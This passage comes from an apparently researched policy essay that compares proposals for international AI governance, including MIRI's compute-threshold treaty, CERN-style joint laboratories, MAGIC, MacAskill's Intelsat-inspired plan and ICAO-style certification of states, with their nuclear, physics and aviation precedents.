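| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times help determine how often inspectors come. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. Frequent visits should reveal whether a state has removed 8 kg of plutonium at once, while the periodic accounts should reveal whether it has taken 700 grams a month for a year.

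The 8 kg figure for plutonium is a convention. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the agency's advisers offered their original estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning. Whatever the right figure is, it changes slowly because the physics of plutonium stays the same.

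### Inspectors without a police force

The Statute requires each report to lead to the next, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the text uses the word "shall" at every stage. But the Statute never defines non-compliance, as the Arms Control Association notes elsewhere, and the Board is a political body, so governments decide whether a technical failure counts. By 2022 the Board had found non-compliance in only six cases, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022).

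After a referral, the agency's own penalties matter little to a state that wants a bomb more than technical assistance. Any stronger action is up to the Security Council or to governments acting alone.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to key facilities since. Iran still admitted them to the Bushehr power plant because Russia insisted, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). In September 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that more than a year had passed since the agency lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where declared material is. The agency's goal was to keep such gaps to one month for highly enriched uranium. Two days later the Board reported Iran to the Security Council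 by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years.

The agency did at least recognize that its knowledge was no longer current, and it said so publicly. An AI inspectorate that could do the same would be useful. But the agency couldn't get its inspectors back in, and the air strikes had made their job harder.

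### A significant quantity for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed equivalents of these numbers for AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Yudkowsky wrote about the Sysop there. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The ban would have covered several models of the time, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

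One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do just under 10^15 operations a second when working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, so a single chip would need about 11,700 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. In the ideal case, doubling the number of chips halves the time. The table gives the time for data centres of different sizes, along with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each would be to find.

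| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

Monthly inspections would often come too late, because a site with 10,000 chips could break the limit in about a day. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of smaller clusters could reach the approval threshold in about a week without telling anyone, but would need two years to reach the banned level.

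Accounting for computer time is also difficult at large sites. Over 90 days, a forbidden run would take up 13% of the capacity of a data centre with 1,000 chips, which an inspector should notice, but only 0.13% at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors there would need to account for the site's work to nearly one part in a thousand, or have some other way of recognising training. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring power use and rerunning samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They also hope for chips that monitor themselves, but cite an estimate that developing ones a competent state could not easily tamper with would take two to five years.

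A more serious problem, which Ho and colleagues had raised in 2023, is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. The table below shows how much compute would be needed over time for an ability that first required 10^24 FLOP, if that trend continued. The last column shows how the IAEA's job would change if the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell at the same rate.

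| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Plutonium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 731 days | 8 kg |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days | 2.7 kg |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 900 g |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 300 g |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 100 g |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 33 g |

After a little over four years, someone could train the once-forbidden model without asking for approval. By Moore's rule of thumb that halving the quantity doubles the inspections, the agency's workload would grow about 81-fold in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone is thought to have reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which would cut the two years of training on 16 chips to about 100 days.

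The treaty's administrators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers. Scher and colleagues instead propose banning research that makes training more efficient. This is the most radical part of their plan, and it is needed because a limit of 10^24 FLOP can be as stable as the 8 kg threshold for plutonium only if people stop discovering better training methods.

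### How AI differs from plutonium

In October 2023 Microsoft brought together specialists on the IAEA and several other agencies to test comparisons between those agencies and AI governance. Microsoft concluded that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which agency it should resemble. Critics of the nuclear comparison raise several separate objections, and research on tracking AI chips answers some much better than others.

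Unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing anything. Inspectors can still monitor the chips needed for training, because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. But Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, and propose only to limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

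Civil uses complicate inspection more for AI than for nuclear power, because inspectors would have to let a huge range of ordinary business continue on the same machines that could do forbidden training. One promising method is to connect chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. This does not help if running a finished model is itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to research on superintelligence. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. A data centre that only ran existing models could therefore be used for some of the research that the draft forbids, even with slow cables.

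Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle. States can sign a treaty and then pass laws that bind their companies, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the ban on chemical weapons. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Military and intelligence data centres are a bigger problem. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which are also where a government would probably hide a secret project.

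The Non-Proliferation Treaty also depends on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, while the strongest states keep their bombs. A similar AI treaty would subject every country to inspection except the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The MIRI draft would require both countries to accept inspection and would give other members the right to own AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. Better cameras and chips could make an agreement easier to trust without giving either government a reason to want one.

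The effects of an atomic bomb were well known by 1946, but nobody has seen a superintelligence or can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore a guess with a safety margin, whereas the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, though also arbitrary, is based on experience with real bombs. The draft also has to meet a stricter standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring bombs, but Scher and colleagues believe that the world would not survive one misaligned superintelligence.

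### The powers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would create a technical body under an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

| | IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear material and plants | AI chips, chip factories, training runs and research |
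| Permission | States decide what to build and declare it | No training above 10^24 FLOP; from 10^22, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Research | No power to forbid it | Technical body decides which AI research to prohibit; inspectors may interview researchers |
| Governing body | Board of 35 states, which votes | United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Suspicious sites | Wider access where a state has accepted the 1997 protocol | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year per country, if the Council agrees |
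| Violations | Report to the Security Council; withdraw help | Sanctions or surrender of chips; members may sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort |
| Leaving | Written notice | A year's notice and removal or destruction of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

Scher and colleagues list precedents for almost every article. They cite the IAEA's more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring chips, the Chemical Weapons Convention for sudden inspections, and the naval treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships, for limits that force countries to give up what they already have. They say that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, and that the case for their effectiveness has to come from the facts about AI. This uses analogy more carefully than most of the 2023 proposals did. They also say that the Executive Council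 emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but this comparison fails because a council of two members with vetoes is very different from a board on which 23 states can outvote three.

Overall, the MIRI draft is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 than to the IAEA. Both make certain operations illegal whatever the motive, which the MIRI draft does by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft also revives the 1946 plan's general licensing power and its control over dangerous research. It does not revive international ownership, since companies could keep their chips and continue to use them for approved work.

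The draft also keeps the veto, which Baruch had wanted to abolish. The Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or declare a violation, so China or the United States could block a case against itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two countries run their own intelligence operations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. More importantly, a member that has credible evidence of a forbidden project may attack it without asking the Council first, and the others promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to keep that promise while foreign missiles are hitting its data centres. The final sanction between great powers would be the threat of war, as Zaidi and Dafoe concluded about the Baruch Plan.

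Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for attacks on data centres. Their draft appeared in November 2025, when the consequences for inspection were less clear than they are now. If a government reacted to such an attack as Iran did, inspectors would lose track of any chips that survived.

The plan has better prospects than its predecessor in one respect. In 1946 only one country had bombs to give up, and the talks stalled over the order of steps. China and the United States both have large AI industries, and the draft suggests that they first exchange information, then test inspection methods together, and only later stop training. The United States would still give up more, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind in 2025, and they list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks.

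### OpenAI's proposal of June 2026

OpenAI has also returned to the idea of an international body that could restrain development. Its chief executive and chief scientist set out the company's plans on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). In one paragraph, they write that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They say one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences can keep pace.

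The new text gives few other details. It does not name the members or specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would declare it, how anyone would check that companies had complied, or what would happen to a company that refused. It also doesn't mention the IAEA. OpenAI's May 2023 post was more specific about powers and included a threshold, audits and inspections.

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to AI to countries and companies that followed the rules. This exchange of technology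 for good behaviour resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would attract countries that have no advanced AI of their own, but it gives China much less reason to join. In September Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not name an organisation to apply them.

An AI agency might also take too long to set up. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The IAEA took about three and a half years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a Statute in force. On the same schedule, an AI agency started in June 2026 would open at the end of 2029.

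In July 2026, staff from several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026), though they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Those tools would have to include a way to see who is training what, because otherwise a company that slowed down could not tell whether its rivals had done the same.

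## A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

Under an inspection system, companies build AI and inspectors try to monitor them. Governments could instead build or study AI in a joint laboratory of their own. Supporters of this idea usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they disagree about what the AI version should do.

### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN through the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from work for military purposes, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

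A Council governs the laboratory, and each member state has one vote. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, a new research programme needs the votes of two thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs the votes of all of them. States pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. On CERN's scale of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the total, or about CHF 252 million, and Estonia pays CHF 2 million.

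Large contributors to CERN have some protection in committee. The Finance Committee could recommend the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) only if it was supported by a majority of states that together paid at least 51% of the contributions. The Council, which makes the decision, needed only a majority of states.

Members accept these terms because they want to use accelerators that they could hardly afford alone. They also lose little by sharing the results, since a country gains no advantage over its neighbours by knowing the mass of a particle. The convention gives CERN no monopoly, so any country may still build its own accelerator, and CERN has to avoid duplicating the work of national laboratories where it can.

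### Three proposals with the same name

Some people want governments to pool their money for public AI research. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought AI was advancing too slowly, and in a 2017 newspaper article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck* (syndicated by Asharq Al-Awsat), he looked "with envy" at CERN's thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. The online overview *CERN for AI* reproduces the passage. CLAIRE, a European research network, has wanted publicly owned AI infrastructure and research since 2018, as its own *CERN for AI* describes.

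Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" in July 2024, mainly to make Europe more competitive, according to the Center for Future Generations (2024), a Brussels think tank. Its own blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, keeps the name but takes its design from ARPA, the American defence research agency. Europe now has two projects of roughly this kind. One is RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science, which Griffin (2026) connects to a call for proposals worth €90–100 million. The other is a public-private laboratory for frontier models, with initial funding of more than €1 billion. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should open in the second quarter of 2027 and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers.

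Others want a joint laboratory that would study how to make the most advanced models safe while companies went on building them. Ho and colleagues proposed one in 2023, the AI Safety Project, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that the world will eventually need a "CERN for AGI" for this purpose.

The most radical version would allow only one project to build the most advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, described it in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, as a thought experiment he called "The Island". Researchers would work on superintelligence in an extremely secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build it would be illegal, and nothing would leave the island for commercial use until it was provably safe.

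Marcus thus wanted a CERN to speed up AI, while Hogarth wanted one to slow it down. Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that it was often unclear whether a proposal was meant to promote safety or capabilities. This confusion is politically useful because it lets a government endorse a "CERN for AI" without deciding which of the two it wants.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) turned the idea of an island into a proposal for an institution. A treaty would create a consortium, perhaps led at first by the United States and China, and its members would ban all training runs above a set limit outside the consortium. The paper suggested 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty two years later. National governments would audit runs above a second, lower threshold. Narrow systems, such as software that reads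 medical scans, could continue as before.

Members would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing companies to block large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, because those companies already track how much computing their customers use. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI as well as renting out computers, so governments would rely on some of the companies they most needed to restrain. Over time, members would also have to keep a register of AI chips and stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty.

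A monopoly makes violations easier to define, as it would have under the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. But inspectors would still have to find forbidden training runs among the permitted work in the world's data centres, so a single project needs a laboratory and most of the apparatus of an AI inspectorate.

The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems, and if not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little empirical evidence that safer designs are possible.

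The first products would be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which MAGIC could share with all members at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would divide the economic gains fairly. These benefits are meant to persuade countries with no AI industry to join. Many states could take part in the ban while only a few selected people did the most advanced research.

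Those people would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", face prison for revealing secrets, and be unable to do similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore.

MAGIC would not be a singleton at first, because its members would keep their armies and could leave. But only MAGIC could lawfully develop the most powerful technology in the world. If it built a superintelligence that no member could resist, whoever directed it would probably be able to suppress any threat to their power, as Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. The rules for directing it therefore matter, yet Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote or how they could remove the consortium's leaders. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium as a form of democratic oversight, in which new work goes ahead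 once "world leaders and AI experts" have judged it safe and beneficial. That phrase could describe a world assembly or a group of a dozen people.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside and call MAGIC one possible scenario. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first pass national bans and then turn them into a treaty.

### How far the comparison holds

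| | CERN | Pooled public research | Joint safety laboratory | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Public | Mostly public | Partly secret | Mostly secret |
| Commercial value | Small and indirect | Moderate | Moderate, if safer products sell | Potentially enormous |
| Military use | Excluded | Hard to exclude | Some | Very large |
| Main cost | Accelerators | Chips and staff | Staff and access to companies' models | The computing that rival companies now buy separately |
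| Others may do the same work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

**Secrecy.** Pooled public research could follow CERN's rule on publication fairly closely, but a safety laboratory would find it harder. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller and less opaque model. If researchers published it, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. The single project, MAGIC, reverses CERN's rule, so Hausenloy and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as their example instead. They say the project, which built the atomic bomb, stayed secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. That was true of the public, but Soviet spies inside the project passed designs to Moscow, and MAGIC would have to worry about spying by foreign governments.

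Hogarth cites CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from dangerous research, but the precedent is weak because nobody was making money from particle collisions when CERN opened. Governments that created a single AI project would have to take an existing business away from some of the world's richest companies. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that merging these companies would be much harder than founding a new institution, and that even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist.

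CERN could renounce military work because high-energy physics had moved away from weapons research. Its convention lets members withhold any information they consider important to their security. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would let a government withhold almost anything, since the same model can write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

**Cost.** CERN's member states will contribute about CHF 1.23 billion (roughly $1.5 billion) in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year. Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate Alphabet would spend the equivalent of CERN's annual contributions in less than three days. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a much larger European laboratory, at €30–35 billion over three years. Its yearly budget would still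 be about 6% of Alphabet's planned spending.

CERN's members pool their money because no one else will build the machine, but a public AI laboratory would compete with companies that have already built better machines. This is a serious problem for a laboratory that hopes to catch up. It matters less for safety research, which could achieve a good deal with modest computing if companies gave researchers access to their models. A single project with no lawful rivals would not be outspent, but governments would have to replace the private investors who now pay for the chips.

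CERN also makes decisions slowly. Its next collider would cost around CHF 15 billion, and Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the 25 member states have spent years consulting physicists and hope to decide by 2028. That pace is workable for particle physics but too slow for AI, where a model would be obsolete before the Council voted on it.

### One project or several

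Pooled research and safety laboratories raise few constitutional questions, since anyone who dislikes them can work elsewhere. The serious disagreement is over the monopoly.

Supporters of a joint laboratory mostly want to end the race to build advanced AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, writes that merging the leading efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project would have many benefits and deserves more serious exploration. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A project with no close rival could pause at a dangerous moment, and he thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. It could also delay military applications and concentrate on protecting one set of models from theft.

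This argument works only if the project has no close rival. A coalition of democracies that left out China might turn a race among companies into a race between blocs, which could be worse. MacAskill wants the project to secure its lead by paying for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade" the lost time for more control over the final steps. Someone who doubts that the project would use its control to slow down should reject the trade, because it would certainly speed up AGI without guaranteeing a later pause.

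A single project could also share safety discoveries that competing companies might keep to themselves. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues for coordinating many groups instead of building a central facility. If, for illustration, five independent teams each had a 20% chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A merged team would have to be more than three times as likely to succeed as each original team to match that. Having many teams can therefore make a discovery more likely, although the risk of catastrophe may favour having few.

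However, the five teams may not be independent, and a success helps little if its owner hides it. The MAGIC proposal suggests a compromise, a network of fewer than ten laboratories that choose their own research directions under common control. This would recover some of the variety but weaken security.

Opponents worry most about concentrated power. A faction that captured the only project would face no competitor, and if the project's leaders wrongly judged a model safe, no rival team could prove them wrong in time. MacAskill replies that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country is, because each member fears the others and will demand checks. This is persuasive if the alternative is a project run by the American government alone, but much less so if it is several private companies under regulation. MacAskill himself lists concentration of power as a main drawback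 of the joint project in that second comparison. He also worries that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions.

The case for a single project depends heavily on what people expect to happen without it. If governments are about to take over AI anyway, an international monopoly spreads power more widely than a national one. If they are not, creating the monopoly is the most dangerous step. The LessWrong essay would avoid the choice by starting with a treaty that bans the most dangerous work and adding inspectors later. It argues that safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which a new laboratory would not provide.

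### Votes and profits on the model of Intelsat

CERN's convention gives little guidance on who should own a profitable monopoly. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar therefore suggested a different precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global communications satellite system.

The United States led in satellites and could have built the system alone. The likely alternative was a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would mostly have served rich countries. American officials also wanted to reach poor countries, to win them over in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations, and two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and other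 companies built the satellites under contract. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits, access to the technology, and contracts for their own firms if they could compete on price and quality.

Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, because new members could never hold more than 17% in total. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, not 50.5%, so the original share was probably nearer 61%.) The American delegate could therefore block anything. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves,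 the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Those three countries could meet that without Europe, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. Its success shows that a leading country may share a valuable technology when it can keep most of the control. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a promising model for an international AGI project, but they do not claim that such a project is desirable.

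MacAskill's 2026 plan applies the CERN model in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and members would need its approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP.

| | CERN | Intelsat, 1964 | MacAskill's plan, 2026 |
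|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | By expected use | By share of ownership, for countries only |
| Largest member's votes | The same as every other member's | About 60% | 52% or more |
| Funding | In proportion to national income | Members' capital and charges for use | Sale of shares |
| Profits | None to divide | To members, by investment | To owners, with 10% of shares for countries in good standing |
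| Work | Own laboratory | Companies under contract | Companies under contract |

The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the rules, including non-members, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. If it made a profit of $1 trillion in one year, the American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. The 10% for countries that obeyed the rules would come to about $12 per person if every country qualified. Americans would also have made most of the investment, but the difference is very large for a technology whose risks everyone would share.

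Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, need two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52%, would need almost all of the other founders' 15% to reach two thirds without other support. But companies can buy up to 23% of the shares, and those shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 of the remaining 77 points) and could reach two thirds alone. MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders. His draft treaty text omits that condition, so the partners might have no say.

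The plan therefore relies on physical safeguards too. Half the computing would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres with a kill switch, and the files that make up each model would be encrypted and divided among the founders. The consultants of 1946 similarly proposed spreading atomic plants among nations, but the idea is less reassuring when half the computing is in one country.

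MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that AGI would matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, and that the United States might refuse to share it beyond its closest allies. They also note that, unlike with satellites, the United States depends on allies for AI chips, which gives those allies more bargaining power.

Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. Intelsat's other founders accepted American dominance partly because the first agreement was temporary. They renegotiated it once their own technology had improved, and from 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes. Following Intelsat, MacAskill would replace his interim treaty within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes first. Europeans could wait for a better deal on satellites, but five years after AGI the United States might no longer need anything its partners had to offer.

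## Certification on the model of civil aviation

In a joint laboratory, governments would build AI themselves or hire companies to build it. The civil aviation model is less drastic. Private companies make and fly the aircraft, each country regulates its own companies, and an international organisation checks whether countries regulate them properly.

### How a standard reaches an airline

In September 1944 President Roosevelt invited governments to Chicago to plan for air travel after the war. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that 52 governments needed only an intense month of talks before they signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December. Microsoft cautions that formal treaties were easier to get at the end of the war than they are now. The Convention leaves every state sovereign over its own airspace. It also set up the International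 Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, whose rules reach an airline in five steps:

1. ICAO sets minimum standards, for example for pilots' licences, with the help of technical panels that draw on industry expertise. A state that departs from a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. A national regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, then licenses crews and airlines. ICAO issues no licences.
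3. ICAO audits the regulators. Its auditors read a country's aviation law, and they also check whether the regulator handles licensing and safety problems competently. If they doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "Significant Safety Concern".
4. ICAO publishes how well each state complies, and it helps those that fall short. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.
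5. Other states decide whether to let the country's airlines in.

Only the last step involves a penalty, and ICAO does not impose it. The FAA assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the European Union has a similar regulation. Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after a charter flight from the resort crashed in the Sinai desert. ICAO does not need enforcement powers of its own, because few countries with an international airline can do without access to the largest markets.

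Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The decline doesn't show how much ICAO contributed, since aircraft and navigation also improved a great deal. Trager and colleagues credit much of the direct effect on safety to the wider network of national regulators, airlines and airports.

### Certifying states instead of companies

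Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI, run by an International AI Organization. (Ho and colleagues had outlined such a body a month earlier, calling it the Advanced AI Governance Organization.) The International AI Organization would certify "jurisdictions", meaning states with their laws and regulators, and those regulators would oversee individual companies. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the international standards in law and show that it could enforce them.

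In the version Trager and colleagues describe, a state would have to require three kinds of licence. The first would cover any model that takes more than about 10^24 FLOP to train, and its developer would have to give the regulator details before training began. The second would cover companies that train such models, and would depend on their security and past conduct. The third would cover operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, who could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same threshold of about 10^24 FLOP.

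Members would enforce the system by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export AI chips to those states. Trager and colleagues think international trade law would probably permit this, because it lets states protect life and their essential security. A state that imposed such a ban might still have to show the World Trade Organization that no less restrictive measure would be enough.

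The main reason to certify states rather than companies is secrecy. Foreign inspectors who examined a leading company's models closely enough to judge their safety could learn how to build them. Under this plan, national regulators inspect the models, so that knowledge stays in the country. But the international body then learns about the companies mostly from their own governments, and a regulator that wants a national champion to win could be lenient in ways that an audit would miss.

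Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail because no state wants to go to the trouble of punishing a violator. This rule would make punishment the default, so states would have to coordinate to spare a violator.

### A failed audit

Suppose a medium-sized country has one large AI developer, which sells $10 billion of services a year: $2 billion at home, $7 billion in member states and $1 billion elsewhere. Auditors find that the regulator licensed the company's newest model without looking at its safety tests.

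The organisation would first tell the government what was wrong and offer to send experts. If the regulator only lacked skilled staff, the matter could end there, as it did in Kyrgyzstan. If the government was protecting the company, the organisation would withdraw the country's certificate. Members' import laws would then apply, and the company would lose 70% of its sales. It also couldn't buy new chips from members, though it could keep using those it had.

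The damage would spread to the company's customers. A foreign carmaker that designs its cars with the model could not sell them in member states until it switched to another supplier. Exporters in the company's home country would have the same problem and would press their government to give way. The developer might also move to a certified country. The government would probably back down within months.

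Denying market access puts pressure on a government to comply, but it gives other countries little direct protection while an unlicensed AI model is still running. An unsafe airline that cannot fly abroad mainly endangers people at home. An unlicensed model, however, could be used to attack computers in a country that had banned it, or to design a pathogen that spread there.

Auditors might well fail the United States today because they would have no published federal rule to compare with the international standard. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the federal review of new models is voluntary, can give officials access for up to 30 days, and follows a framework that the White House does not plan to release. The government does still restrain companies. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was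 regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

If the United States lost its certificate, members would have to give up American AI and everything made with it, which would hurt many of them more than it would hurt the United States. The American government could retaliate by withholding Nvidia's chips and the best models. Members would have some leverage, because the United States needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but Taiwan in particular would hesitate to use that leverage against the country it relies on for protection.

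The rule that makes enforcement compulsory could then destroy the system. Suppose 30 of the 40 other members keep buying American AI. Those 30 lose their certificates too, and the remaining ten must stop trading AI products with them and the United States. The ten would almost certainly change the rule instead. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that would weaken or end the agreement.

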